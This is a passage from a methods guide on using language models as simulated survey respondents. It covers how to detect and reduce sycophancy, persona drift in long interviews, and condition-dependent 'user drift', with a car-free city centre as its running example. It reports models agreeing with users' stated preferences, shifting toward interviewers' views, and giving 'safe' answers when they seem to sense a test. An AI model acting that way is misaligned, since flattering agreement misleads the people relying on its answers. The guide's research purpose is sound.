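| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

On average, "right?" reduced agreement. Later generations of models also tended to be more resistant, at least to the first form of the question. With that form, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often than with the neutral question, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Early Claude models agreed at least 4 points more often and later ones much less often, with Claude 3 Haiku at +7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at −39.

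The newer models can still be sycophantic. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. The newer models seem to resist a particular way of asking, perhaps because of their training, but still agree with the same preference when the user simply states it. A researcher who tests simulated residents only with "right?" might therefore wrongly conclude that they aren't sycophantic.

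The choice of neutral question matters just as much. Adding "right?" appeared to lower agreement by 17 points when the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?" but by only 1.4 points when it named both options, although the models were almost the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with only 2% of the neutral questions that named both options, so "right?" could hardly lower its agreement further. Two studies of sycophancy can therefore get different results simply because their neutral questions differ. Comparing "right?" with "maybe?" avoids this problem, because the two sentences differ in only one word.

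All 106 models answered as assistants, so these results don't show how a simulated van driver would react to "right?". The researcher can test this by repeating the procedure with the persona added.

### Pressure over several turns

A single question may not put enough pressure on a model to reveal sycophancy. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested models in five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics. One simulated user supported a claim, another opposed it, and a third was undecided. In one set of conversations, these users kept asking for the model's opinion, and in the other they argued about the topic without asking for it. Another model then judged which side the final reply took. The researchers counted a model as sycophantic on a topic if it agreed with both the supporter and the opponent.

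The 13 assistants tested were sycophantic on a median of 50% of topics when users asked for an opinion and 78.9% when they argued. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 21% to 87%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 34% to 95%. But Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 8% in both conditions, and Kimi K2 was less sycophantic when users argued. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the wording of the prompt.

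To adapt this test, the researcher gives the model the persona of a driver and has one interviewer argue for the car-free centre and another against it. The researcher also needs a third, neutral interviewer, because if the simulated driver's opinion changes with that interviewer too, the cause is more likely persona drift than sycophancy.

The results are harder to interpret for simulated residents than for assistants, because real people sometimes change their minds when they hear a good argument, so some simulated residents should too. The clearest sign of failure is a persona whose description gives a strong reason for one view, such as a daily delivery round in the centre, but who still ends up agreeing with whichever interviewer is asking.

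### Bad ideas among the good ones

Product tests need a different check, because a simulated consumer who likes everything may not be responding to the interviewer. The researcher can include a few ideas that real people have already rejected or that have an obvious flaw, and present them the same way as the serious ones.

In the city, the planted idea might be to close the centre to buses and delivery vans as well, with no replacement. Suppose real residents rate the original plan 3.4 out of 5 and the planted one 1.8, while simulated residents rate them 4.2 and 3.9. The simulated residents still rank the two plans correctly, but the gap between their ratings is only 0.3 points, compared with 1.6 for real residents. A council that saw only the 3.9 would wrongly conclude that the planted plan was popular.

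Rankings may therefore be more trustworthy than ratings. However, *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reports reproducing both the human ranking of consumer products and the distribution of their ratings. Simulated consumers answered in their own words, and a program converted the meaning of each answer into a rating. The method is promising, but planted bad ideas would still be a sensible check, since companies rarely test products they already know to be terrible.

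### Simulated customers who do not walk away

Purchases are a better comparison than ratings, because what people say does not always match how they spend their money. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for a partner for an adult child, and 793 of them eventually paid.

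In the main experiment, Chen stopped 374 of these conversations at up to three points each. At each point, a model received the customer's profile and the real conversation so far, and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then assigned the real message and the simulated one each to one of five stages, from resisting to deciding to buy. Because both messages followed the same conversation, differences between them could not come from what the sales agent had said.

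| Stage | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulated non-buyers resisted about half as often as the real ones and considered buying almost twice as often. Where one real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked "How much?" The model did not inflate the share who were about to buy, which was 4.3% in both groups, but it portrayed customers who were losing interest as still considering a purchase.

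On average, the simulation made non-buyers 0.40 stages too eager and eventual buyers 0.09 stages too eager. Chen concludes from the smaller figure that it reproduced buyers almost exactly, but the table shows that simulated buyers also considered buying 13 points too often.

The gap between real and simulated customers also varied with the sales agent's tactics. After a sales pitch, 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones were considering a purchase. After a neutral question, the shares were 3.5% and 4.7%. A company that used simulated customers to choose between the two would greatly overestimate the pitch's advantage.

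These results concern simulated respondents directly, unlike most research on sycophancy. But they come from a single service in a single country, and a language model judged the stages. The results were similar when Chen used a second model, from another developer, to play the customers, and when a different model did the judging.

### Changing the wording

Neutral, third-person wording has the best measured results of any remedy for socially approved answers. Chapala and colleagues gave three models 5,441 demographic personas and ten questions from the American National Election Studies, then compared the models' answers with real participants' answers. They reworded the questions by removing words such as "good" and "bad", asking about policies instead of groups where possible, and asking what "this respondent" would think. For the car-free centre, "Do you think it is good to close the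 centre to cars?" would become "Would this resident want the city to close the centre to private cars, or keep it open?"

They also tried two extra instructions. In one, they asked for logical answers based on evidence. In the other, they assured the respondent that nobody would judge the answers and asked for sincerity, as researchers often do when surveying people on sensitive subjects. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between GPT-4.1 mini's answers and the human answers, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap.

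| Prompt | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original survey wording | 0.103 | 0.090 |
| Neutral, third-person wording | 0.079 | 0.068 |
| Request for logical answers | 0.143 | 0.135 |
| Request for sincere answers | 0.148 | 0.127 |

The new wording reduced the distance by about a quarter, and a higher temperature reduced it a little further. Asking for sincerity increased the distance by 44% at temperature zero. Chapala and colleagues suspect that mentioning honesty and judgement makes the model respond as if its own behaviour were being tested, so it chooses the safest answer.

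The new wording brought the answers closer to the human ones on nine of the ten questions for Llama 3.1 8B and six for GPT-4.1 mini, but produced significant gains on only two for Llama 3.1 70B. It made GPT-4.1 mini's answers on income inequality, health insurance and gun regulation worse. If a model is wrong about what people think, making it less cautious may only make the mistake more visible. The rewritten questions changed several things at once, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from using the third person.

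A different instruction appears to have helped in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which had 37 models answer questionnaires about work in the role of Lithuanian employees. The instruction was to use the whole answer scale and not to adjust answers for social desirability. In pilot runs without it, several models mostly chose the middle of the scale. Most of the benefit may have come from the request to use the whole scale, however. Running a study with and without such an instruction, and comparing both versions with human answers, would show whether it makes the simulated answers more accurate.

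Balanced wording counters acquiescence. In the city example, it reduced the estimate from 77% to 69.5%. It works only if the reversed statement accurately expresses the opposite of the original. When Chapala and colleagues used only reversed questions, the average distance for GPT-4.1 mini rose to 0.242, although they could reverse only six of the ten questions. It is therefore better to average the results from both directions than to replace one with the other, and to drop any statement that has no clear opposite.

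### Hiding what the sponsor wants

In experiments with people, researchers usually conceal the exact purpose so that participants do not try to help. The same precaution makes sense for models, which may recognise a test and work out its purpose, as *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) points out. The prompts in *Plausible but Not Valid* left out its hypotheses and the names of the traits that the questions were meant to measure.

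For the city, this means deleting sentences such as "We are excited to share our plans" and not naming the organisation that paid for the study. It is uncertain how much this would help with simulated respondents. In Parikh's tests of assistants, stated preferences raised agreement by 24 points, and describing the user's political group was enough to shift the answers of all 13 assistant models tested by Fu and colleagues. Removing the opinion but leaving the sponsor's name in the prompt may therefore achieve little.

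Saved information about the user can have a similar effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people, then asked models for personal advice with and without this context. When the models received a summary of the user, overly agreeable advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change significantly for GPT 5.1. This study also tested assistants rather than simulated respondents, but the precautions are easy to take. Researchers should switch off the memory feature, start each simulated interview in a new session, and avoid running the study from a personal account where they have discussed their hopes for the project.

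### Giving respondents permission to lose interest

Chen also told the simulated customers that they could be uninterested or impatient, avoid the subject, or not reply. Their average enthusiasm went from 0.24 stages too high to 0.04 too low. However, the non-buyers were still 0.10 stages too eager, and the buyers were now 0.19 stages too reluctant. The gap between the two groups' errors hardly changed, going from 0.30 stages to 0.29. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

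This is probably too pessimistic. The model sees the profile and the conversation so far, but the real customer also knows whether they want to pay. Even a simulation with the right mix of eager and reluctant replies would make future non-buyers look too eager and future buyers too reluctant, because it cannot tell them apart perfectly. The instruction may therefore help estimate how many customers will lose interest, even though it does not help identify which ones.

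Reducing agreement can also go too far. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compared simulated and human participants in interviews with AI interviewers and found that the simulated participants were more open about their discomfort. They said things like "I don't really want to get into it", and the interviewer moved on. Human participants who felt uncomfortable often said nothing at the time and mentioned it in the survey afterwards. A prompt that encourages simulated residents to object could widen this difference, so the researcher should repeat the tests after every change to the prompt and check for too little agreement as well as too much.

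## Testing for and reducing persona drift in long interviews

Persona drift occurs in conversations, where earlier questions and answers come between the persona and the current question. Researchers can avoid this by sending each question on its own, directly after the persona. They can't do that for every question in an interview or focus group, because follow-up questions make sense only if the model also receives the earlier answers.

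### What drifts and where it goes

The retired mechanic who left school at fifteen could drift in at least four ways. He might get his own history wrong and mention his years at college. He might give up his opposition to the car-free centre. He might go from grumpy to polished. He might also know too much, and explain "modal shift", the planners' term for people switching from one form of transport to another. These changes can occur separately, so a mechanic who still gives the right age and job may already sound like a planning consultant. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) mentions simulated patients with depression who became cheerful after a single exchange, and simulated school pupils who reasoned like postgraduates.

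In most of the evidence, the persona gives way to the model's default assistant character. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and a vampire, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models' knowledge of the character, their style and their ability to stay in the role all declined. Their scores on a personality test moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model without a persona. Their answers also became harder to distinguish from no-persona answers, with 41% fewer distinctive word patterns by the last round. Every conversation fit within the models' context windows, so the persona was still in the input when the models stopped following it.

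Models drifted more slowly when the user asked about the character's life and tastes, as an interviewer would, than when the user asked for recipes and travel plans. Larger models also drifted, but less than smaller ones. The size of these effects may not carry over to surveys, because a vampire is a more vivid persona than a suburban commuter and few interviews last 100 rounds.

A simulated respondent can also drift towards its conversation partner. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of LLaMA 2 talk to each other under different instructions. For example, one might have to answer joyfully and the other in French. Within eight rounds, the copy under test followed its own instruction less and had begun to follow its partner's. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, studied a stronger form called echoing,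 in which one speaker takes over the other's role. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations between a simulated client and an adviser, depending on which models played the two parts.

When an AI conducts the interviews, it may contribute to the simulated respondents' persona drift. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate for 20 turns and found that some influenced their partners much more than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced other models' style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The study used debates rather than interviews, but changing the interviewer model halfway through a study may well change how the respondents behave.

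### Why the persona loses its influence

One explanation is that the persona becomes a small part of a growing text. To produce each new token, a language model combines information from all the earlier tokens, giving each one a weight. Researchers call these weights attention, and they add up to 1. The share that goes to the opening instructions is

π(t) = Σ αₜ,ᵢ, summed over the tokens i of the instructions,

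where αₜ,ᵢ is the weight of token i when the model produces token t. If the weights were always equal, a persona of 200 tokens would get 10% of the attention in a conversation of 2,000 tokens and 2.5% in one of 8,000.

Li and colleagues instead found that the share of attention on the instructions stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next, after the other speaker had added text. They call this attention decay. Their illustration comes from one part of a small 2023 model, and they say it shows only that attention decay and drift occur together. Forcing more attention onto the instructions also made the model follow them better. This is somewhat stronger evidence that attention decay causes drift, although the extra attention could help even if something else had caused the drift.

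Another explanation concerns the assistant character itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models while they played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activity for each role and subtracted the mean across all roles from the activity of the default assistant. The difference is a direction in the model's internal activity, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how much the model is behaving like its default assistant.

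To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the models' activity along it. When Qwen 3 32B was instructed to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When it was pushed away from the assistant end, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Models pushed further often produced mystical or theatrical prose. A single direction therefore influences how fully a model takes on a role, and simulating a survey respondent depends on the model doing so.

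However, Lu and colleagues measured drift away from the assistant character, not simulated respondents' drift back to it. They followed ordinary assistants, without personas, in philosophical and therapy-like conversations.

One of their findings may still matter for interviews. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Requests for practical tasks and technical explanations kept the models close to the assistant character. If simulated respondents behave in the same way, "List three advantages of the plan" will pull the mechanic towards the assistant at any point in the interview, while "What did you do the last time you went into town?" may bring him back. Attention decay implies that drift gets worse as the interview gets longer, whatever the interviewer asks. Both accounts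 may be partly right.

### Asking a copy of the conversation

The simplest test is to ask the same questions at several points in the interview. The researcher shouldn't put them in the interview itself, though. "How old were you when you left school?" reminds the model of its persona, so the test would reduce the drift that it is supposed to measure. Li and colleagues solved this by putting the question to a copy of the conversation, and later studies have used variations of their method. For the city interviews, it works like this:

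1. Write about a dozen probe questions that the persona answers directly or by clear implication.
2. Put each question to the model with the persona but before any conversation. These are the answers at turn 0.
3. Put the same questions to the model without the persona, to find out what the plain assistant answers.
4. Run the interview and save the transcript. At fixed points, copy the transcript, add one probe question, record the answer and delete the copy.
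5. Continue the interview from the original transcript, which contains no trace of the probe.

Each copy should contain only one probe, since the answer to one can influence the next. The comparison also has to stay within one experimental condition, because the condition itself can change a respondent's unstated traits.

Suppose the researcher interviews the mechanic for 24 turns, where a turn is one question and one answer. The interviewer is an AI that has let slip its support for the car-free centre. There are 12 probe questions, including these four:

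| Probe question | Answer at turn 0 | Answer without a persona | What the interviewer said | Answer at turn 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How old were you when you left school? | Fifteen | It is an AI and had no schooling | Nothing | Fifteen |
| Would you still shop in town? | "No chance" | Lists several factors | Nothing | Lists several factors |
| Should the city close the centre to cars? | No | Sees both sides | Yes | Yes |
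| What does "modal shift" mean? | Doesn't know | Defines it | Defined it at turn 18 | Defines it |

The answer about school has not changed. The answer about shopping now matches what the model says without a persona, so it has drifted towards the assistant. The answer about closing the centre now matches the interviewer's view, which suggests sycophancy. The definition of "modal shift" now matches both the interviewer's and the one the model gives without a persona, so the cause of the change is unclear.

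The researcher sorts all 12 answers in this way at each point:

| The answer matches | Turn 0 | Turn 8 | Turn 16 | Turn 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The persona | 12 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| The model without a persona | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| The interviewer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both the model without a persona and the interviewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Half of the answers have changed by turn 24. Four of the six changes are drift towards the assistant and only one is clearly towards the interviewer, so repeating the persona would probably help this interview more than making the interviewer neutral.

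A second interview can settle doubtful cases. If the mechanic still comes to support the car-free centre when the interviewer opposes it, he is not agreeing with the interviewer. A real mechanic could have learned the term "modal shift" from the explanation at turn 18, so the answer that uses it may not be an error. The researcher can test this by repeating the interview without that explanation.

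Some answers change by chance, so the researcher should ask each probe several times at turn 0. If one answer in 12 typically differs between repetitions, the single change at turn 8 is not evidence of drift. The test also needs many personas, because the researcher can infer little about the rest of the sample from one mechanic's 12 answers.

Researchers need a way to judge what each answer matches. Li and colleagues used small programs, such as one that detects French, but this method works only for very simple instructions. Luo and Laban calculated how similar in meaning each answer was to the one given before the conversation. That works for any question, but it measures only how far the answer has moved, not in which direction. To separate drift from sycophancy, researchers also have to compare each answer with the no-persona answer and the interviewer's view.

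### Three consistency scores

Probes cover only the topics the researcher thought to ask about. Abdulhai and colleagues instead scored everything the simulated person said. They used a second language model as a judge, J, which returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 otherwise. They defined three scores for a persona P and its replies r₁ to r_T.

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of replies that fit the persona:

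(1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ).

Line-to-line consistency is the share of replies that fit every earlier reply:

(1/(T − 1)) Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ), with the minimum taken over all i < t.

Because the score is the minimum across all earlier replies, contradicting any one of them gives the new reply a score of 0. If the mechanic says at question 5 that he never takes the tram and at question 20 that he takes it every day, the reply to question 20 scores 0, even though the persona doesn't mention trams.

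Q&A consistency starts from K questions about the persona. After every turn, a model infers from the conversation how the person would answer each one, and the judge compares this with the answer according to the persona:

(1/TK) Σ Σ J(aₖ, âₜ,ₖ),

where aₖ is the answer according to the persona and âₜ,ₖ the one inferred at turn t.

The scores can differ widely for the same conversations. When Llama 8B played a person chatting about everyday life, its line-to-line consistency was 0.99 but its prompt-to-line consistency was only 0.62. It almost never contradicted itself, but more than a third of its replies did not fit the persona, which a check for contradictions alone would have missed.

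The judge agreed with human raters 80% of the time on average, more often than the raters agreed with each other. But agreement was only about 50% for Q&A consistency in everyday chat. Rating a few dozen replies by hand is a sensible step before relying on such a score.

### Describing the persona without acting like it

A simulated respondent can stop behaving like its persona and still describe that persona correctly when asked. The clearest evidence comes from studies that borrow a method from clinical psychology, in which a patient and someone who knows them fill in matching questionnaires about the patient.

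Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, gave seven models personas with strong, moderate or weak symptoms of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder). Each simulated person had an 18-turn conversation with a neutral listener. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the simulated person completed a standard ADHD questionnaire about itself. Three of the seven models also served as observers and completed the matching version from the conversation alone, without seeing the persona. Both versions run from 0 to 36. Between turns 6 and 18, the scores changed as follows:

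| Persona | Change in self-description | Change in observers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms | +0.2 | −3.5 |
| Moderate symptoms | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| Weak symptoms | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The simulated people's own answers showed no change, but the observers saw fewer and fewer symptoms. For strong symptoms, the observers' ratings fell most for GPT 5.1 (5.5 points) and least for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.6 points). These figures probably understate the change because the observers rated everything said so far, including the early part of the conversation.

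A questionnaire may be a poor guide to behaviour even before any drift. Without a persona, the same models gave themselves an average of 14.7 points in a single-answer test, while the observers gave them 2.2. Asking the mechanic "Are you a blunt person?" is therefore a weak test. A better one is to ask him about the buses and have someone else rate how blunt his answer is.

The raters in *Stable Personas* were also language models, but there is some reason to trust their ratings. Five psychologists independently rated 20 of the texts, and their average ratings agreed closely with the models' average. However, each of those texts was a single account of a working day, and the three models agreed with each other less as the conversations got longer.

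For a survey, the researcher can build a simple scale from the persona. Raters might score the mechanic from 0 to 3 on bluntness, use of technical terms, reference to his own experience and length of answer. They should see short extracts in random order, without the persona or the question numbers, since a rater who knows an extract comes from the end of the interview may see drift because they expect it.

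### Choosing questions that keep the respondent in role

In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared free conversation with a fixed script. The simulated students had nine exchanges about school. In the free version, another model asked whatever seemed natural. In the scripted version, the students answered three prepared questions, about lectures, group work and homework, each followed by "Can you help me understand that better?" and "What do you mean by that?" The script reduced the drift in observers' ratings by up to 97%.

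That is good news for survey researchers, who usually have a fixed interview guide. It also raises doubts about how much of the drift in free conversation is real. Every three exchanges, the script brought up a new situation in which someone with ADHD might be distracted, such as a lecture or homework. A free conversation may move on to subjects where symptoms would not come up. Comparing early and late answers is therefore fair only if the questions give the persona equal opportunity to show itself. Researchers can achieve this by varying the order of the topics between interviews.

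The format of the transcript also matters when an AI conducts the interview. Chat software usually labels each line as coming from the user or the assistant, which can be confusing when two models talk to each other. Luo and Laban stored each speaker's name and relabelled the transcript before every reply, so that each model saw its own lines as "self" and the other's as "partner". In their human checks, echoing fell to 0% for all nine pairs of models. Ordinary drift fell only modestly, and for one model the drift in what the simulated person wanted hardly changed. There is still little reason not to relabel, since it requires no special access to the model.

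Shorter sessions should also reduce drift but not eliminate it, since Li and colleagues found it within eight rounds. Splitting a 40-question interview into four sessions of ten, each beginning with the persona, would keep drift from building up over the whole interview. Each new session must also include the mechanic's earlier factual answers, or the model may invent a different number of grandchildren each time.

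Summarising the conversation and continuing from the summary is riskier. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 models in long programming sessions and found that compacting the conversation this way did not reliably reset drift. Those models were working as assistants, not as respondents, but a summary written by a model that has already drifted may well carry the drift into the next session. Copying only the factual answers, word for word, seems safer.

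### Repeating and correcting the persona

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest comparison of remedies. It used 1,200 conversations in which a simulated student with strong or moderate ADHD symptoms told a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 from each speaker. Four models played the student: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. The same four models, without seeing the persona, rated each stretch of four turns for symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

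They tested three kinds of correction. The first repeated the whole persona, and the second was a two-sentence reminder to stay in character. For the third, a monitoring model compared the student's latest ratings with those from the start and wrote a specific instruction, such as to show more restlessness. The student received each correction before a single reply, and the software then removed it from the conversation.

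The full persona and the short reminder each came in a fixed version, given to the student after turns 8, 16 and 24, and an adaptive version, given only when the ratings had moved too far from their starting point. The specific corrections were always adaptive.

| Correction | Rating at start | Rating at end | Reduction in rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
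| Short reminder, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific corrections, adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every correction slowed the decline but did not stop it. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, which had no significant effect for students with moderate symptoms. This matters for surveys because most respondents have moderate traits.

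Adaptive timing had no overall advantage over fixed timing and led to more corrections, with a median of four for the full persona and five for the reminder, compared with three at fixed times. Fixed timing can correct the respondent earlier because an adaptive system has to detect drift first. Another threshold might have given a different result, but a researcher who only wants to repeat the persona can do so at fixed intervals without constant monitoring.

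Specific corrections slowed the decline after turn 8 by 87%, but they reduced the total decline by only 61% because much of it occurred before then. Without corrections, the rating fell by about 20 points, roughly 8 of them by turn 8. With specific corrections, it still fell by 7.7 points.

The specific corrections may also have improved the scores more than the portrayals, because the monitoring model based its instructions on the same 18 symptoms that the raters scored. A student told to seem restless will score higher for restlessness, whether or not the rest of the character has become more convincing. Leins and colleagues describe this part of their study as exploratory for such reasons. They also point out that the starting behaviour served as the target, so a student who began with an inaccurate portrayal would be corrected back to it.

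By turn 8 the students had each given only four replies, hardly enough text to obscure the persona. The early drop seems more likely to have occurred because they described many symptoms in their first account of the day and then answered follow-up questions about one incident at a time. If so, part of the decline in this study, too, comes from the course of the conversation and not from a failure to follow the persona.

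None of these simulated people were answering a survey, and ADHD symptoms are easier to observe than an attitude to parking. A sensible plan for the mechanic would be to repeat the full persona every few questions, starting early, and compare the probe answers with those from interviews without repetition. In a smaller follow-up by Leins and colleagues, increasing the repetitions from three to five reduced the decline only slightly, so more frequent repetition may soon stop helping.

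If the repetitions fail, specific corrections are worth trying, such as "Your last answers were long and balanced. Answer the next question in a sentence or two, from your own experience." The researcher should then measure success with something the correction does not mention, such as the mechanic's factual knowledge.

### Changing the model

Researchers who run an open model on their own computers can also train it to stay in persona. Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They rewarded each reply according to the judge's rating of how well it fitted the persona. They summarise the result as a reduction in inconsistency of over 55%. Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% in everyday conversation, 37.6% for simulated patients and 20.6% for simulated students, and it stayed high in longer conversations.

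The training used the same kind of score as the evaluation, so here too the model may have learned to satisfy the judge. Human raters also found an improvement, but they rated only ten conversations. The model has only eight billion parameters, so it is unclear how much a far larger one would gain.

Li and colleagues developed split-softmax, a method that changes the model's attention directly. It raises the share π of attention that goes to the instructions to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total remains 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. For the same loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test, split-softmax kept LLaMA 2 at least as close to its instructions as repeating them did. Split-softmax worked better early in the conversation, and repetition worked better later. Both methods made the model less accurate when applied strongly,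 so a researcher who repeats the persona very often should check that the respondent still understands the questions.

The Assistant Axis suggests another method. Lu and colleagues kept models in their assistant character by limiting how far their internal activity could move along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where h is the activity at one layer of the model, v is the direction of the axis and τ is the limit. If the activity falls below τ on the axis, the formula raises it to τ, and otherwise it does nothing. This reduced harmful replies to manipulative prompts by nearly 60% without making the models less capable. A simulated respondent needs the opposite, a limit on how close it can get to the assistant. Replacing "min" with "max" in the formula would provide one, but Lu and colleagues did not test this on simulated respondents. Their mystical economists suggest that the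 limit would need careful adjustment.

### How much should a respondent change?

Perfect consistency is the wrong target for opinions. Real people contradict themselves for no good reason, and they also change their minds when they learn something new. A driver may start an interview opposed to the car-free centre, hear that disabled residents can keep their parking spaces, and finish it undecided. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that such changes happen and that the paper's scores may penalise justified ones.

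Different answers therefore need different standards of consistency. The age at which the mechanic left school should never change. His view of the plan can change if something in the transcript gives him a reason. His manner might soften as he gets used to the interviewer, but he should not start to sound more educated.

To find out how much change is normal, the researcher has to interview people. A random half of the participants can answer the question at the start and the other half at the end, since asking the same people twice would encourage them to repeat themselves, and nobody can copy a human conversation. The simulated respondents then go through the same procedure.

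Suppose 61% of real residents asked at the start of an interview support the car-free centre, compared with 66% of those asked at the end, after discussing the plan in detail. Among simulated residents, support rises from 61% to 80%. A rise of 5 points is realistic because the interview changed some people's minds, so a correction that held support at 61% would make the simulation worse. Apart from sampling error, the other 14 points are excess change, and the probe answers can show whether they come from drift towards the assistant or agreement with the interviewer.

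## Checking that the same persona stays the same across experimental conditions

Researchers often use simulated respondents to compare two messages, prices or products. In studies of people, researchers randomly assign each person to one version and compare the two groups, because someone who has seen one version can't unsee it. With simulated respondents, they can copy a persona, show each copy a different version, and treat the difference between the answers as the effect. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, describe this as a within-persona counterfactual design.

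The comparison is fair only if both copies are still the same person when they answer. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, a Google DeepMind study, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) show that the experimental condition often changes the simulated respondent's unstated traits, a problem they call user drift. Unlike persona drift, which builds up over a conversation, user drift can affect the first answer.

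### How one persona becomes two people

A short persona leaves most traits unspecified. "A 47-year-old woman in the outer suburbs" may or may not own a car, have children or work in the city centre. The model fills in these traits using everything in its input, including the message the researcher is testing.

Suppose the city wants to compare two messages about the car-free centre. The air message promises cleaner air for children walking to school. The shuttle message promises parking at the edge of the centre and a free bus from there. People who write about parking usually have a car, so the model is more likely to answer as a driver after the shuttle message.

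Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with two AI health coaches and a simulated 30-year-old man. The model may respond as a serious athlete would to the coach who discusses exercise in technical terms, but as a less active man to the coach who keeps to general terms. If the simulated man is happier with the second coach, that coach may be better, or the less active man may be easier to please.

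Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had already found such shifts in pricing experiments. They gave GPT-4o mini 40 grocery products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price, and asked it to fill in details that the experiment should not affect. When the current price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiry date. Changing one price in an experiment does not change what the customer paid before, although these details may well go together in real shops.

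The simulated demand was also implausible. As the price increased, the share of simulated customers who would buy rose and then fell, even when the price of zero was excluded. Among 991 people who answered the same question, the share fell steadily.

### The effect in a trial and the effect in a simulation

In the notation of Lin and colleagues, A is the condition, here 0 for the air message and 1 for the shuttle message. Y is the answer, and Y(0) and Y(1) are the answers the same person would give after each message. A randomised trial estimates the average treatment effect,

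τᴬᵀᴱ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the average. A simulation yields the observed effect,

τᵒᵇˢ = E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0],

which is the average answer after the shuttle message minus the average answer after the air message.

The two can differ because each average depends on who is answering. If L is the set of traits in the persona and X the full set of a person's traits, then

E[Y | A = a, L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | A = a, L),

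summed over all possible X. The first factor is how a certain kind of person answers after message a, and the second is how common that kind of person is. In a randomised trial, the second factor is the same for both messages, because people had their traits before anyone assigned them a message. In a simulation, it can change with the message.

Suppose 60% of the simulated residents own a car after the air message and 75% after the shuttle message, and no other trait changes:

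| | Air message | Shuttle message |
|---|---|---|
| Own a car | 60% | 75% |
| Support among car owners | 50% | 55% |
| Support among other residents | 80% | 85% |
| Support overall | 62% | 62.5% |

The shuttle message is 5 points better among car owners and 5 points better among everyone else, but the observed effect is only half a point. The message also produced more car owners, who like the plan less, and this lowered overall support by 4.5 points. Lin and colleagues call this part the selection bias, δ, and show that

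τᴬᵀᴱ = τᵒᵇˢ − δ.

Here that is 0.5 − (−4.5) = 5 points. Drift can just as easily exaggerate an effect. If car owners had supported the plan more than other residents did, the shuttle message would have looked more effective than it was.

### Asking about things the message cannot change

Researchers can't calculate δ directly because they never see all the traits the model has filled in, but they can ask about some of them. A negative control outcome is a trait that the experiment cannot change, measured to see whether it changes anyway. For example, reading a message doesn't change whether someone owns a car, so car ownership should be equally common after both messages.

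A good control must also be sensitive to the drift that matters. In the book experiment by Lin and colleagues, demographic controls such as race hardly changed for some models, even though the estimated effect kept changing as the personas became more detailed. For the city, car ownership, the usual way of getting to work and having school-age children are better controls than citizenship. "How worried are you about air pollution?" would be a bad control because the air message might well change real people's answers.

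As with the probe questions for persona drift, the researcher should put each control question to a separate copy of the conversation.

### Is a distance of 0.15 more than chance?

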